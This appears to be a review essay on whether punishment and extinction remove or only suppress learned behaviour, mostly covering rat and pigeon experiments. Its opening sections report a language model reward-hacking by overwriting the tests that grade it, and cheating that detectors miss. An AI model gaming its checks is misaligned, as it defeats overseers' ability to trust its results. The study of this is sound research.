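# Punishment, extinction and whether penalties remove or only suppress learned motivations

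## What punishment, extinction and removal mean

In the psychology of learning, punishment and extinction are procedures that make a learned behaviour less frequent. Punishment adds an unpleasant consequence after the behaviour, while extinction withholds the reward that used to follow it. Animals usually stop under either procedure, but they often start again in a different place, after some weeks, or when the behaviour is rewarded again. Psychologists have studied these returns since Ivan Pavlov's work on dogs in the 1920s. People who train artificial neural networks now face a similar problem. When they subtract points from a system's reward for doing something unwanted, the system does it less, but they need to know whether the tendency has gone.

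In *A comparison of renewal, spontaneous recovery, and reacquisition after punishment and extinction*, Broomer and Bouton (2022) taught hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets. They then put the rats in a second chamber with a different floor, smell and wall pattern, where pressing still earned pellets but sometimes also brought a half-second foot shock. Within four days the rats pressed far less.

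Some language models that earn reward when their answers pass an automatic check find ways to collect it without doing the task, for instance by overwriting the tests that grade them. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that earlier training had left prone to cheat. The experimenters subtracted a fixed amount from the reward each time they detected cheating. Larger penalties reduced cheating more, including on programming problems from outside the model's training, where the cheating rate fell from 38% to 15% on one set and from 14% to 3% on another.

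The rat may have lost its tendency to press, or it may only have stopped showing it. Similarly, the model's lower cheating rate could mean that it has lost its tendency to cheat or only that it shows it less often.

### Reinforcement, punishment and extinction

Reinforcement is any consequence that makes a response more frequent, an idea that goes back to Edward Thorndike's "law of effect". Punishment is an unpleasant consequence that makes a response less frequent. A shock so weak that the animal notices it but carries on is therefore not a punisher, as Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally (2018) point out in *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment*.

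Psychologists call punishment positive when a response adds something unpleasant, as when a child touches a hot pan and gets burned. Punishment is negative when the response takes away something pleasant, as when a teenager who comes home late loses her phone for the evening.

Negative punishment is easy to confuse with extinction because the learner ends up without a reward in both, but only in negative punishment does the response cause the loss. A parent who cancels a promised ice cream because of a tantrum is using negative punishment, since the child would otherwise have got it. A parent who used to give in to tantrums and now ignores them is using extinction, since the child gets no ice cream with or without a tantrum. The word "extinction" refers to both this procedure and the decline in responding that it produces, but it does not mean that the learning is gone.

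Marchant, Campbell and colleagues (2018), in *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment*, stress another difference between punishment and extinction. An extinguished rat has stopped responding in the absence of the reward, while a punished rat has stopped with the reward still available. They think the punished rat is the better model of a human drinker or drug user who gives up, since people usually quit because of the negative consequences and rarely because the drug has stopped working or become impossible to get.

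A rat that presses a punished lever less often may have learned that pressing brings shock, or it may have learned to fear the chamber, in which case it freezes and does less of everything. To distinguish the two, Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues recommend adding a second lever that never brings shock. If the rat avoids only the punished lever, it has learned about the response, whereas avoiding both levers indicates fear. Typically, fear dominates early and then fades, while avoidance of the punished lever grows.

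### Learned motivations, suppression and removal

In the two-lever experiment that Marchant and colleagues describe, the rats came to press the punished lever less and the safe lever more. They were still working for the same reward, so a response can decline while the motivation behind it remains.

A learned motivation is an internal influence, acquired in training, that pushes behaviour towards a particular result in some range of situations. It need not involve feelings or conscious wishes. In a rat, it might be whatever makes the animal work for pellets in a chamber with a lever. In a language model, it might be a pattern in the network that makes the model more likely to pass tests by any available means, including overwriting them.

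A related word, "shard", comes from shard theory, a research programme about how reinforcement shapes what a learner pursues. *Shard Theory*, an overview of the programme, uses the word for computations that steer behaviour and become active only in certain contexts. Every shard is therefore a learned motivation. The overview's example is a baby who once got a lollipop into his mouth and now reaches for bright red discs when he sees them. When no red disc is in view, the reaching computation is inactive but still present. The overview acknowledges that the theory will probably fail, but the word is useful even if it does.

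Suppression means that the behaviour has stopped but the tendency that produced it is still present and can act again. Removal means that the tendency is gone. Nobody can observe a tendency directly, so a claim of removal needs a test whose result depends on whether the tendency survives.

When a behaviour returns without new training, some of what was learned must have survived. Its continued absence is weaker evidence of removal, because the tester may not have found the circumstances that would bring it back. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues write that severe punishers stop a response completely and permanently, but even this does not show that the underlying tendency has been removed, because a tendency can be suppressed permanently.

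The evidence is fairly clear that extinction does not destroy the original learning. *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning* (Bouton, 2002) reviews several decades of experiments and concludes that the animal learns a second meaning for the signal and keeps both. Bouton compares the extinguished signal to an ambiguous word, such as a shout of "Fire!", which means one thing in a cinema and another at a shooting range. On this view, the lever has come to mean both "food" and "no food", and the animal's behaviour depends on which meaning the present situation brings to mind.

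### Five ways a stopped response returns

In this literature, context means the place, time or other circumstances in which an animal learns something or is tested. Bouton includes the room, the effects of a drug, mood, hunger, recent events and the passage of time.

Renewal is the return of a stopped response when the context changes. For example, a boy may stop having tantrums with a therapist at a clinic, then have one at home the same week. The effect is strongest when an animal returns to the place where it first learned the response, but it often occurs in a third place with no history of reward. Leaving the place of extinction is then enough to bring the response back, which suggests that the animal had learned something closer to "not here" than to "not any more". Renewal also occurs in people. Bouton describes an experiment in which students afraid of spiders spent one session getting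 used to a tarantula, either in a room or on a patio. A week later, about 30% of the distress they had lost had returned if they met the spider in the other place, compared with about 7.5% in the same place.

Spontaneous recovery is the return of an extinguished response after time has passed, without further training. Pavlov trained dogs to salivate at the sound of a metronome that announced food, then sounded it without food until they stopped. After a break of minutes to hours, they salivated at the sound again. Anselme and Güntürkün (2026), in *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild*, compare this with the way bumblebees and hummingbirds return to emptied flowers once the nectar has had time to refill. Bouton explains spontaneous recovery as a form of renewal in which the context that changes is time rather than place. Some evidence supports this, since a cue that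 reminds the animal of extinction weakens both spontaneous recovery and renewal.

In reinstatement, the response returns after the learner encounters the original reward or shock again, without having to do anything for it. Anselme and Güntürkün give the example of a smoker who used to smoke in company. He quits and no longer has that company, then starts smoking again after one sociable evening. In the laboratory, a rat learns to fear a tone that comes before shocks, then learns to ignore it. The experimenter gives a few shocks without the tone, and the next day the tone frightens the rat again. Bouton's group found that the fear returned only when the rat received these shocks in the chamber where they later tested the tone.

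Reacquisition is different because the old connection holds again, so the response is rewarded again, or the bad event again follows the signal. Reacquisition is called "rapid" when it is faster than the first learning. Bouton's example is a boy whom other children teased about his weight until any group of them made him anxious. After therapy and a move to a new school he is at ease, but one mild tease from a new friend brings the whole fear back. Relearning alone does not show that the original learning survived, because an animal could be learning from scratch. Faster relearning does suggest that some of it survived, but it can survive even when relearning is slow. After many extinction trials, relearning can be slower than the first learning, and Bouton reports this in animals whose original learning was demonstrably intact.

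*Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery* (Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik, 2026) defines resurgence, the last of the five, as the return of an extinguished response when conditions worsen for a more recently rewarded one. For example, a girl who used to whine for attention learns to ask politely instead. When her parents get busy and stop answering polite requests, she starts whining again. A smaller or less frequent reward for the newer response can be enough to cause resurgence. This worries clinicians, who often treat self-injury and aggression by rewarding an alternative behavior and then rewarding it less often.

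### Rewards and penalties in machine learning

A learning program's policy is the learned rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model, the actions are pieces of text. Reward is a number that a checker or a person assigns to what the program did. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to make well-rewarded actions more probable.

Many methods compare an action's reward with a baseline, the expected reward, to determine whether the action was well-rewarded. The advantage is the reward received minus the baseline. An action becomes more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. If the expected reward on a coding task is 0.6 and an answer that cheats earns the full 1, the advantage is 0.4 and cheating becomes more likely.

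A penalty term is an amount that developers subtract from the reward when they detect an unwanted behaviour. If they subtract 0.75 for cheating, a cheating answer that would have earned 1 earns 0.25. Its advantage is then minus 0.35, so cheating becomes less likely. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) notes that an additive penalty like this subtracts the same amount however large the reward is. The detector is often a second language model that judges the answer. Cheating that it misses still earns the full reward of 1.

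Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a narrower set of data or rewards. It can add, suppress or restore a behaviour. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) points out that models whose weights anyone can download are often fine-tuned again after release, so a model may change after its developer last examines it.

### A shock and a low reward

A rat feels a shock, but a penalty in machine learning is a lower number that a training algorithm uses to change the network's weights, the numerical settings that determine its output. This works whether or not the network feels anything, so the penalty is not evidence about whether a network can feel. One popular theory of punishment holds that shocks, losses and other punishers all engage an aversive system that opposes appetite, though Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues call the supposed equivalence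 of punishers poorly understood. A penalty term is not designed to engage any such system. Only the half of the definition of punishment about behaviour becoming less frequent therefore applies to machines.

The rat experiences the press and the shock together and can come to expect the shock after the press, whereas a language model in the usual set-up never receives its reward as input. After the model finishes its answer, the algorithm calculates the reward and updates the weights. Training may still build into the network some representation of what draws a penalty, but that would have to be shown case by case.

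Strictly speaking, spontaneous recovery has no counterpart in a network with fixed weights, because the weights don't change between sessions, whereas a rat's brain does. Something similar could happen if the model's input included the date or another sign of the time, but that would be a change of context and so a form of renewal. Renewal and reacquisition carry over easily. Researchers can test for renewal by changing the prompt, and for reacquisition by training the network again and counting the steps until the behavior returns.

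Because a network's weights are fixed during testing, an experimenter can test it a thousand times without changing it. Testing a rat does change it, because every unrewarded press during the test adds a little more extinction. An experimenter can also make identical copies of a network and retrain each one differently.

Rats, dogs, game-playing programs and language models become comparable once each case answers the same four questions:

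- What had the learner learned?
- What did the trainers penalise, or stop rewarding?
- Which behaviour stopped?
- Which behaviour came back, and under which test?

The first answers are easy for the rat described at the start. It had learned to press for pellets, and the experimenters punished pressing while still delivering the pellets. The rat stopped pressing in the second chamber. Whether it had stopped pressing anywhere else falls under the fourth question.

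## Rats punished for pressing a lever, from Skinner to a re-test in 2023

Unlike Broomer and Bouton, the experimenters in the oldest laboratory work on punished lever-pressing stopped the food before punishing the rats for pressing. They wanted to know whether punishment would speed up extinction, because if it did, it might be removing some of what the rats had learned.

### Skinner's slaps

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner, who invented the lever box, published his punishment experiments in 1938. He pictured training as filling a store of responses, which he called the reserve. During extinction the rat uses up the reserve, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. If punishment were the reverse of reward, each punished press would remove extra responses from the reserve, and a punished rat would press fewer times in total than an unpunished one before it stopped.

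Skinner punished lever presses with a slap on the paw, delivered by an electric hammer that jerked the lever upwards. He gave two groups of four rats occasional pellets for three days, then stopped the food and let them press for two hours on each of two days. One group got a slap for every press during the first ten minutes. Those rats pressed much less than the others for some time, but by the end of the second day both groups had made practically the same number of presses. The slapped rats caught up without any more food, so the slaps had only postponed their presses. Skinner concluded that a slap puts the rat into an emotional state in which it temporarily stops doing anything connected with feeding.

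Another of his experiments seemed to point the other way. He slapped four rats for the last forty minutes of one session and all of the next. When he switched the hammer off, they still hardly pressed, as if the reserve were empty. Skinner thought the prolonged slapping had left them so afraid that they pressed too seldom to learn that the slaps had stopped. When he brought the food back, their pressing rose much as it had in the original training.

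The groups were tiny, and the slap was mild. Rats that had got used to it kept pressing at their normal rate even when every press brought a slap. Skinner warned against assuming that a strong shock would work in the same way.

### Estes's shocks

In *Outline of a Theory of Punishment*, Estes (1967) looks back on the electric shock experiments he published as a monograph in 1944. He had suspected that punishment looked weak in earlier work only because the punishers were weak. Shock reliably suppressed lever pressing, and stronger or longer shock suppressed it more and for longer. He began to think that punishment was the opposite of reward after all, but the way pressing came back changed his mind.

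In his main experimental example, rats first earned pellets at four-minute intervals, some for one hour and others for five. He then stopped the food for all of them and, during a forty-minute session, shocked two of the three groups for every press. On each of the next four days, all the rats had an hour with neither food nor shock. If shock simply added to the effect of extinction, the punished rats should have kept declining from their low level, but they pressed more once the shocks stopped. The punished group with one hour of training rejoined the curve of the unpunished rats. This comparison is fair because the unpunished rats had also trained for one hour, and the result agrees with Skinner. The group with five hours of training rose above that curve, but this comparison is loose because rats with more training might have pressed more anyway.

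Church's review *The Varied Effects of Punishment on Behavior* (1963) describes three more experiments from the monograph. Ten minutes of mild shock made no difference to extinction. Ten minutes of severe shock reduced the number of presses the rats made before they met the standard for having stopped, but not the time they took to reach it. This is the best evidence for the view that punishment only suppresses a response and that extinction is what removes it. However, an hour of severe shock reduced both, so the monograph also contained some evidence against this view.

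Estes explained the recovery by fear. He and Skinner had found in 1941 that a rat stops working for food during a signal that precedes an unavoidable shock. In a punished rat, the lever and the box could act as that signal, so the rat would stop pressing out of fear and start again as the fear faded.

If punishment suppresses pressing by making rats afraid of the box, shocks unrelated to pressing should suppress it too. Estes shocked rats about every thirty seconds for ten minutes, but never during or just after a press, and they slowed about as much as rats he had shocked for pressing. Fear should also fade faster in rats that spend time in the box without shock. To test this, Estes punished two groups for ten minutes, then removed the levers and put one group back in the boxes for two hours. When he returned the levers, that group recovered much faster than the group that had stayed out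 of the boxes. The two hours in the box had given the rats no practice at pressing and no food, so their tendency to press must have survived the punishment.

By 1967 Estes had revised the theory. He now proposed that a response needs both a learned connection to the situation and support from a drive such as hunger, and that pain, or the expectation of it, dampens the hunger system. On this account, a punished rat still has the connection between lever and pressing but lacks the motivation to act on it while expecting a shock.

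### Fear of the box and avoidance of the response

Church gathered evidence that fear of the situation isn't the whole explanation, because it matters whether the rat's own pressing causes the shocks. In an experiment by Hunt and Brady, one group of rats got a shock for every press during a three-minute signal. Another group got two shocks at the end of the signal whatever they did. Both groups almost completely stopped pressing during the signal, but the rats with unavoidable shocks crouched and froze, while the punished rats started to press and broke off. The rats with unavoidable shocks also pressed less between signals, and their suppression lasted longer after the shocks ended.

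Estes probably found so little difference because severe shock stops nearly all behavior. Church expected the difference to be clearest with weak shocks, and he cites a shock of 0.28 milliamperes that was too weak to make rats fear a signal but strong enough to punish a response.

A fair comparison also needs both groups to get the same number of shocks at the same times. Pairing the animals so that one rat's presses deliver shocks to both achieves this, but Church showed that it biases the results. Suppose that shock suppresses pressing more in some rats than in others, no matter which rat causes it. If the passive partner is the more sensitive rat, it stops first, and the active rat soon stops too because its own presses keep shocking it. If the active rat is the more sensitive one, it stops, the shocks end for both, and the partner can keep pressing. On average the passive partners will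 press more, and the experimenter will wrongly conclude that rats are suppressed more by shocks they cause themselves.

Gregory, Diefenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Brain Architecture of Punishment Learning*, avoided the problem by comparing each animal with itself. Eight mice had two levers, available in alternating five-minute periods, and each lever delivered a pellet about every thirty seconds. On one lever, every eighth press brought a half-second shock of 0.3 milliamperes. During the next five minutes, the experimenters replayed the same shocks at the same times while the mouse worked on the other lever, regardless of what it did there. Over three days, the mice pressed the first lever less and less relative to the second, and they did not avoid the second. They had learned which action caused the shock. Eight mice is a small sample, and the result applies to mild shock, but fear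 of the box or the number of shocks would not easily explain it.

Rats that fear a shock about equally can also differ in how much they avoid the lever that leads to it. *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection* describes 48 rats with two food levers, one of which the experimenters linked to shock and to a signal for shock. The experimenters grouped the rats by how much they slowed on that lever. Fifteen avoided it strongly, while the other 33 slowed only modestly and did so on both levers. The two groups had pressed equally fast for food before the shocks began. The signal for shock suppressed both groups about equally, so the 33 also feared the shock, even though they kept pressing the lever that led to it.

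Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues describe a stricter version of the two-lever test, in which the experimenter punishes a rat for pressing a lever but not for lifting it. Both actions happen in the same spot, so fear of that spot would reduce both. A decline in pressing alone resembles the effect of a penalty on one kind of output more closely than general fear does.

### The shock as a signal about food

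In 1966 Nathan Azrin and William Holz offered another explanation for why Estes's rats resumed pressing. During training the rats had received food and no shocks. The shocks began just as the food stopped, so they might have signaled that pressing no longer produced food. When the shocks ended, the signal ended too, and the box was again like the one in which the rats had earned pellets. On this explanation the shock works partly as information, and the rats don't need to get over any fear to press again.

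Church describes an experiment in which Holz and Azrin gave pigeons some sessions where pecking brought both food and shock, and others where it brought neither. When the experimenters later gave the shocks without any food, the birds pecked far faster than they did with no shock and no food, because the shock had become a sign that food was available. They did this even with a shock that had earlier halved their rate of pecking.

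Estes's design cannot separate the two explanations, because both predict that pressing will rise when the shocks end. Shahan, Sutton and colleagues (2023), in *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment*, separated them by giving some rats shocks along with food from the start. They ran three groups through four phases, with food in the first phase only:

| Phase 1, with food | Phase 2, no food | Phase 3, no food | Phase 4, no food |
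|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | Shock | No shock | No shock |
| Shock | No shock | Shock | No shock |
| No shock | Shock | No shock | No shock |

The bottom row is close to Estes's procedure. For the rats in the other two rows, shock had been paired with food. If they treated it as a signal for food, turning it off should have made them press less, and turning it on again should have made them press more. If the shock mattered because it hurt, the opposite should have happened.

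Shahan and colleagues found some evidence that the shock acted as a signal in the group whose training had been free of shock. The other changes in pressing all appeared to result from the shock being unpleasant. So Azrin and Holz were partly right about the kind of experiment Estes ran, but the signal explains only part of what punishment does. However, Azrin and Holz's pigeons had learned both that shock came with food and that no shock meant no food, whereas none of these rats had learned both before the food stopped. Longer training of that kind might give the signal more influence in rats too.

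The 2023 experiment also bears on an older argument that punishment must be weaker or more superficial than reward because its effects wear off. Shahan and colleagues object that this argument assumes rewards strengthen behaviour directly, an assumption they reject. Estes had reached a similar view by 1967, when he wrote that he had been looking for the wrong kind of symmetry. Temporary effects are not unique to punishment, since pressing for food declines when the food stops, just as pressing suppressed by shock increases when the shock stops.

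### When the effect of punishment lasts

How long punishment suppresses a behavior depends on its intensity, though many psychologists concluded from Skinner and Estes that the effect is always temporary. Church classified the effects by intensity. As shocks get stronger, an animal may ignore them, slow down and then recover completely, slow down permanently, or stop altogether. Karsh trained rats to run down an eight-foot alley for food, then gave them a shock with the food once a day for forty days. At 75 volts they ran like rats that got no shock. At 150 volts they slowed but kept running, and at 300 or 600 volts they stopped within a few trials. Azrin found a similar pattern in pigeons, whose pecking did not visibly change at 10 volts, slowed at 80 and stopped completely at 130.

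The animal's history with the shock also matters. Miller trained rats to run down an alley for food, then gave them a 335-volt shock when they picked it up. The shock affected them much less if he had raised the voltage gradually over the last 75 training runs. Delay weakens punishment too. Kamin taught rats to cross a box to avoid a shock, then shocked them for crossing, either immediately or up to forty seconds later. The longer the delay, the more they kept crossing, but even a forty-second delay reduced crossing compared with no shock. Punishment also depends on how often it follows the response. A shock that suppresses pecking when it follows most pecks may have no effect when it follows only occasional ones.

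Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues report that giving an animal a second way to earn the reward helps to suppress the punished response. They also warn that a shock becomes less unpleasant to the animal if it regularly comes just before food. This could happen in any experiment that shocks a rat at the moment it earns a pellet.

Strong punishment at the right moment can have a quick and lasting effect. Church describes ten dogs that Lichtenstein shocked on the foreleg as they began to eat from a food dispenser. They stopped eating after fewer than two shocks on average and refused the food there, offered twenty times a day, on each of the next three days. Three other dogs were shocked when the food appeared, before they began to eat, and they went on eating. Masserman shocked cats or hit them with a blast of air as they ate, and most of them refused food in the apparatus for months,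 although they were very hungry.

In 1967, Boe and Church repeated Skinner's experiment with shock instead of a slap. Rats that received strong shock for a short period early in extinction did not catch up with the unshocked rats in later sessions. In another experiment of the period, every punished rat eventually stopped pressing, and some still would not press two weeks later, including several that had been punished least often.

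None of this shows that strong punishment erases the original learning. Lichtenstein's dogs completely stopped eating in the place where they were punished, but nobody would say they had lost the tendency to eat. Church also mentions an experiment by Klee in which rats had to jump at one of two doors, and half the jumps brought food while the other half brought punishment. A rat might starve rather than jump, though it was still hungry. The parallel is imperfect because hunger, unlike lever pressing, is unlearned.

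Lasting suppression of lever pressing can also sustain itself, as Skinner saw in his first slapped rats, because a rat that never presses never finds out that pressing has become safe. Its fear of the lever persists, and its knowledge that the lever once brought food may persist too. Bringing the food back doesn't reliably show whether that knowledge survived, because a frightened rat may be slow to start pressing again even if it remembers the pellets. A better test is to look for renewal or spontaneous recovery, and Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues note that both can occur after punishment.

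## Punishment and extinction compared in the same experiments

Renewal and spontaneous recovery can follow either punishment or extinction, but for a long time it was hard to say whether behavior returns less after one than after the other, because laboratories had used different amounts of training, different shocks and different tests. Broomer and Bouton compared the two directly. They trained all their rats in the same way, used punishment to stop some from responding and extinction to stop the others, and then gave them all the same tests.

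### Renewal and spontaneous recovery

The first experiment used 32 hungry male rats and two kinds of chamber, A and B. One kind had diagonal stripes and smelled of anise, the other had blue circles and smelled of coconut, and each served as chamber A for some of the rats. For six days, pressing the lever in chamber A earned a pellet about every thirty seconds. The rats spent just as long in chamber B, without a lever or food, so that neither place would be strange to them later. Then the lever moved to chamber B for four days, and the rats had one of three experiences there:

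- Twelve punished rats earned pellets as before, but about every ninety seconds a press also brought a shock of 0.5 milliamperes.
- Twelve "yoked" rats earned pellets too, and each got a shock whenever its partner in the punished group did, whatever it was doing at the time.
- Eight extinguished rats got neither pellets nor shocks.

On the last day, each rat had ten minutes with the lever in each chamber, with no food and no shocks.

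The punished rats could earn pellets throughout, so the shock could not become a sign that the food had stopped, as it might have done in Estes's experiments. The extinguished rats slowed down more on the first day, but punishment had the greater effect by the end. Broomer and Bouton suspect that the early difference came partly from the move to chamber B, because rats press less when the lever appears in a new place. The punished rats still earned pellets there, as they had in training, while the extinguished rats had lost both the old chamber and the food.

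The yoked rats pressed more slowly at first but returned to their training rate by the fourth day, so shocks unrelated to their pressing did not suppress it for long. Church's warning about paired animals applies to this group, but Gregory and colleagues reached the same conclusion using mice as their own controls.

In the test, both the punished and the extinguished rats pressed more in chamber A than in chamber B. The two groups did not differ in either chamber. The yoked rats pressed equally in both. Returning to chamber A therefore revived pressing about as much after four days of shocks as after four days without food. With groups of twelve and eight, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

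To test spontaneous recovery, Broomer and Bouton used sixteen new rats and a single chamber. After four days of punishment or extinction, the rats spent a week in their home cages and then had the lever back, again with no food or shocks. In the first minute, both groups pressed faster than in the last minute before the break, and by similar amounts. The first experiment had given some evidence of an overnight difference, with punished rats recovering more than extinguished rats between the early sessions and less between the later ones. But the punished rats could still earn pellets when those sessions began, and the extinguished rats could not, so the week-long test is the fairer one.

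Broomer and Bouton excluded one rat from this experiment and one from the next because each pressed unusually often throughout punishment. Their results therefore come from rats on which punishment worked.

### Relearning

The two groups did differ in the last experiment. Eight extinguished rats and seven punished rats went back to the original arrangement for three days, with pellets for pressing and no shocks. The extinguished rats relearned much faster than they had first learned, while the punished rats relearned at about the same speed as they had first learned.

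The punished rats probably still had what they had learned about the lever, but something kept them from acting on it even when the food was available. Rats given the same punishment had just shown renewal and spontaneous recovery, which they could not have done if the learning had gone. The speed of relearning alone would suggest removal, since a rat that had lost everything it knew about the lever would relearn at the same speed.

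Broomer and Bouton explain the difference by treating recent food as a context, much like a room. An extinguished rat learns to stop pressing while no pellets are coming. When the pellets return, the situation resembles the original training, and the rat resumes pressing as quickly as it does in chamber A. A punished rat learns to stop while pellets are still coming, so its situation changes less at relearning and its restraint carries over.

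They expected this result before running the experiment, which supports the explanation. The explanation also fits two older findings. Rats that get an occasional pellet during extinction relearn more slowly afterwards, and Rey and colleagues found that free pellets during a test revived pressing more after extinction than after negative punishment.

Other explanations are possible. By the end of the four days, punishment had suppressed pressing more completely than extinction had, so the punished rats may have had more pressing to regain. Broomer and Bouton reply that stronger suppression should also have reduced renewal and spontaneous recovery, and it reduced neither. This is a good reply, though it compares different rats in different tests, and the renewal and spontaneous recovery tests included no food. Punished rats also have more to learn. The first pellet shows an extinguished rat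 that pressing produces food again, but a punished rat has to press many times before it can tell that the shocks have stopped. Broomer and Bouton acknowledge that they could not make the change from the punishment or extinction phase to the test equally large for both groups.

The match in speed between relearning and first learning may be partly a coincidence. An untrained rat starts slowly because it doesn't know what the lever does, while a punished rat starts slowly because it is withholding the response. Broomer and Bouton tried only one shock intensity and four days of punishment, and a milder or stronger treatment might have produced faster or slower relearning.

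### New learning laid over old

Broomer and Bouton interpret all three results as interference, in which later learning disrupts earlier learning without replacing it. This extends Bouton's account of extinction to punishment with shocks. In both cases, the rat learns to hold back in particular circumstances, so it holds back less when the place, time or food changes. The main alternative is that punishment or extinction weakens the original learning itself, and some models allow for both interference and weakening.

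A sceptic could explain renewal after punishment more simply. Chamber B is where the shocks happened, so the rat may just dislike it and feel freer in chamber A. The yoked rats are some evidence against this, and Bouton and Schepers (2014), in *Renewal after the punishment of free operant behavior*, had already provided stronger evidence. They trained rats in chamber A and punished them in chamber B until pressing stopped completely. Pressing returned strongly in chamber A, and in another experiment it also returned in a neutral third chamber. They then taught rats two responses and reversed the roles of the chambers:

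| | In chamber A | In chamber B |
|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | Food | Food and occasional shocks |
| Response 2 | Food and occasional shocks | Food |

In each chamber, both responses had earned food and one had also brought shocks. Response 1 returned only in chamber A and response 2 only in chamber B. The rats had therefore learned to withhold a particular response in a particular place. If they had disliked a chamber as a whole, they would have made both responses less often there.

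Todd (2013), in *Mechanisms of renewal after the extinction of instrumental behavior*, used the same arrangement with extinction, giving rats a lever to press and a chain to pull. Each response returned when he tested it outside the chamber where it had been extinguished. Punishment and extinction therefore also look alike in this respect.

The two-response experiments also provide evidence about what rats learn when they stop responding. Bouton's comparison with an ambiguous word suggests that the animal uses the place to determine which of two meanings applies. If chamber B were a general signal that responses there have bad consequences, it should have suppressed any response with a similar history, but it did not suppress response 2. Broomer and Bouton therefore think that the chamber directly inhibits the particular response, which is also how Bouton and Todd (2014), in *A fundamental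 role for context in instrumental learning and extinction*, explain the extinction of lever pressing. *Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse*, a recent review of drug studies, instead describes punishment as teaching a competing expectation that the action now leads to something unpleasant. The two-response experiment does not rule this out, because a rat could expect a shock for response 1 in chamber B and nowhere else.

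If the rat's restraint depends on the place where it was learned, leaving that place should be enough to bring some pressing back. The evidence for this is less consistent. *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding* (Khoo, Sciascia and colleagues, 2020) lists eleven earlier studies of lever pressing and similar responses, and in all of them a return to the training place revived the response. Seven of the studies also trained and extinguished rats in one place and then tested them somewhere else. Only two of these found renewal, one of them *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior* (Bouton, Todd and colleagues, 2011). Renewal was more consistent when rats were trained in one place, extinguished in a second and tested in a third, though one study found it there for sugar and not for alcohol.

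Khoo and colleagues then ran their own experiments with 69 rats, which learned that a sound announced alcohol or sugar water. The extinguished reaction to the sound returned when the rats went back to the training chamber. In a third chamber it returned weakly, if at all, and it did not return in rats that had undergone extinction in the training chamber and then moved elsewhere. The training chamber itself therefore probably contributes to the strong renewal there, because pressing was rewarded in it.

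The behavior that returns after extinction resembles what the rats originally learned. Benavides, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats*, gave six rats a row of five levers, of which only the middle one produced rewards, and the rats concentrated their presses around it. During extinction in another chamber, they pressed less and spread their presses more widely. Back in the first chamber, most of the rats clustered their presses again, in a pattern closer to training than to late extinction. Increased restlessness would not have produced this clustering. However, the effect was small, with the rats pressing at no more than about a quarter of their training rate, and when all the levers had produced rewards during training, only some rats returned to their old pattern.

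### What a rat still knows after extinction

Renewal shows that some learning survived, but not how much, or whether the rat still connects the response with its particular food. Rescorla (1996), in *Response-outcome associations remain functional through interference treatments*, tested that connection without waiting for the response to return, by making one food repulsive. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for pellets and pull a chain for sugar water. The experimenter removes the lever and chain, gives the rat pellets and then injects lithium chloride, which makes it ill, until it refuses pellets. When the lever and chain return, and neither delivers anything, the rat presses the lever less than it pulls the chain. It can only do this if it still knows that the lever gave pellets.

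Rescorla applied this test to extinction with sixteen rats. For some of them, the lever first earned pellets and the chain earned sugar water. Neither earned anything for the next five days. He then swapped the foods, so that the lever earned sugar water and the chain earned pellets. Both responses had now earned pellets, but only the lever's connection with pellets had been through extinction. If extinction had weakened that connection, making the rats dislike pellets should have reduced pulling more than pressing. After the rats were made to dislike pellets, they pressed and pulled equally often.

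Extinction might have weakened the connection, which could then have recovered during the ten days Rescorla took to make a food repulsive by making the rats ill. To check for this, he had also trained the same rats to poke their noses into a hole and pull a handle. He rewarded only one of these responses in the first phase and only the other after the swap. If ten days were enough to restore early learning, the rats should have gone back to the response rewarded first. They still preferred the one rewarded last, although its share of their responses fell from 79% to 68%. Early learning had recovered a little, but probably not enough to explain the result with the lever and the chain.

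Rescorla's conclusion has two remaining weaknesses. It depends on finding no difference, and he would also have found none if the rats' dislike of the food had stopped affecting their choices after so much training. A further experiment showed that the dislike still affected their choices, but it replaced the old food with a new one and had no extinction phase. Rescorla also acknowledges that one response can recover more fully than another, so the nose poke and the handle may be an imperfect guide to the lever.

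Even so, the result agrees with his earlier work. Rescorla (1993) describes experiments in which the connections between a response and its food and between a signal and the food both survived extinction. He suggests that extinction teaches a rat not to make a particular response but leaves its knowledge of the food intact. This might happen because the situation comes to inhibit the response, or because the rat associates the response with the frustration of getting nothing. The first possibility is close to what Bouton and Schepers later inferred from their punished rats. Rescorla did not punish any rats in these experiments, so the case that punishment also leaves this knowledge intact still depends on the ways the response comes back.

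### Rats that press for alcohol and cocaine

Addiction researchers use the same designs with drugs in place of pellets. Since 2002 they have trained rats to press for a drug in one chamber, extinguished the pressing in another and then returned the rats to the first. Marchant and colleagues report that the rats then resume pressing for heroin, cocaine, alcohol, nicotine and methamphetamine. In 2013 Marchant's group introduced a version in which the drug stays available in the second chamber and shocks make the rats stop pressing. Rats trained with alcohol or cocaine also resume pressing when returned to the first chamber after these shocks.

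*Reduced alcohol‐seeking in male offspring of sires exposed to alcohol self‐administration* describes a typical version. In the second chamber, half of the presses that earned alcohol also brought a half-second shock. The experimenters began at 0.2 milliamperes and raised the shock from session to session to 0.6, or to 0.7 for rats still pressing more than 25 times after three sessions. They then tested the rats for twenty minutes in each chamber, without alcohol or shocks. Every shocked press also delivered alcohol, which may have weakened the shock's effect in the way Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues describe, so the procedure may underestimate how effective punishment can be.

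In these experiments too, the rats stopped pressing only when their own presses caused the shocks. Shocks at random times had no effect on pressing for alcohol in the second chamber, and yoked shocks had no effect on pressing for cocaine. The punished rats relapsed in the chamber where they had learned to drink. *Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse* concludes that punishment teaches rats something about a place and does not reduce their wanting in general.

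Marchant and colleagues speculate that something similar happens to people who relapse at home after leaving a prison or residential clinic where using drugs meant losing privileges.
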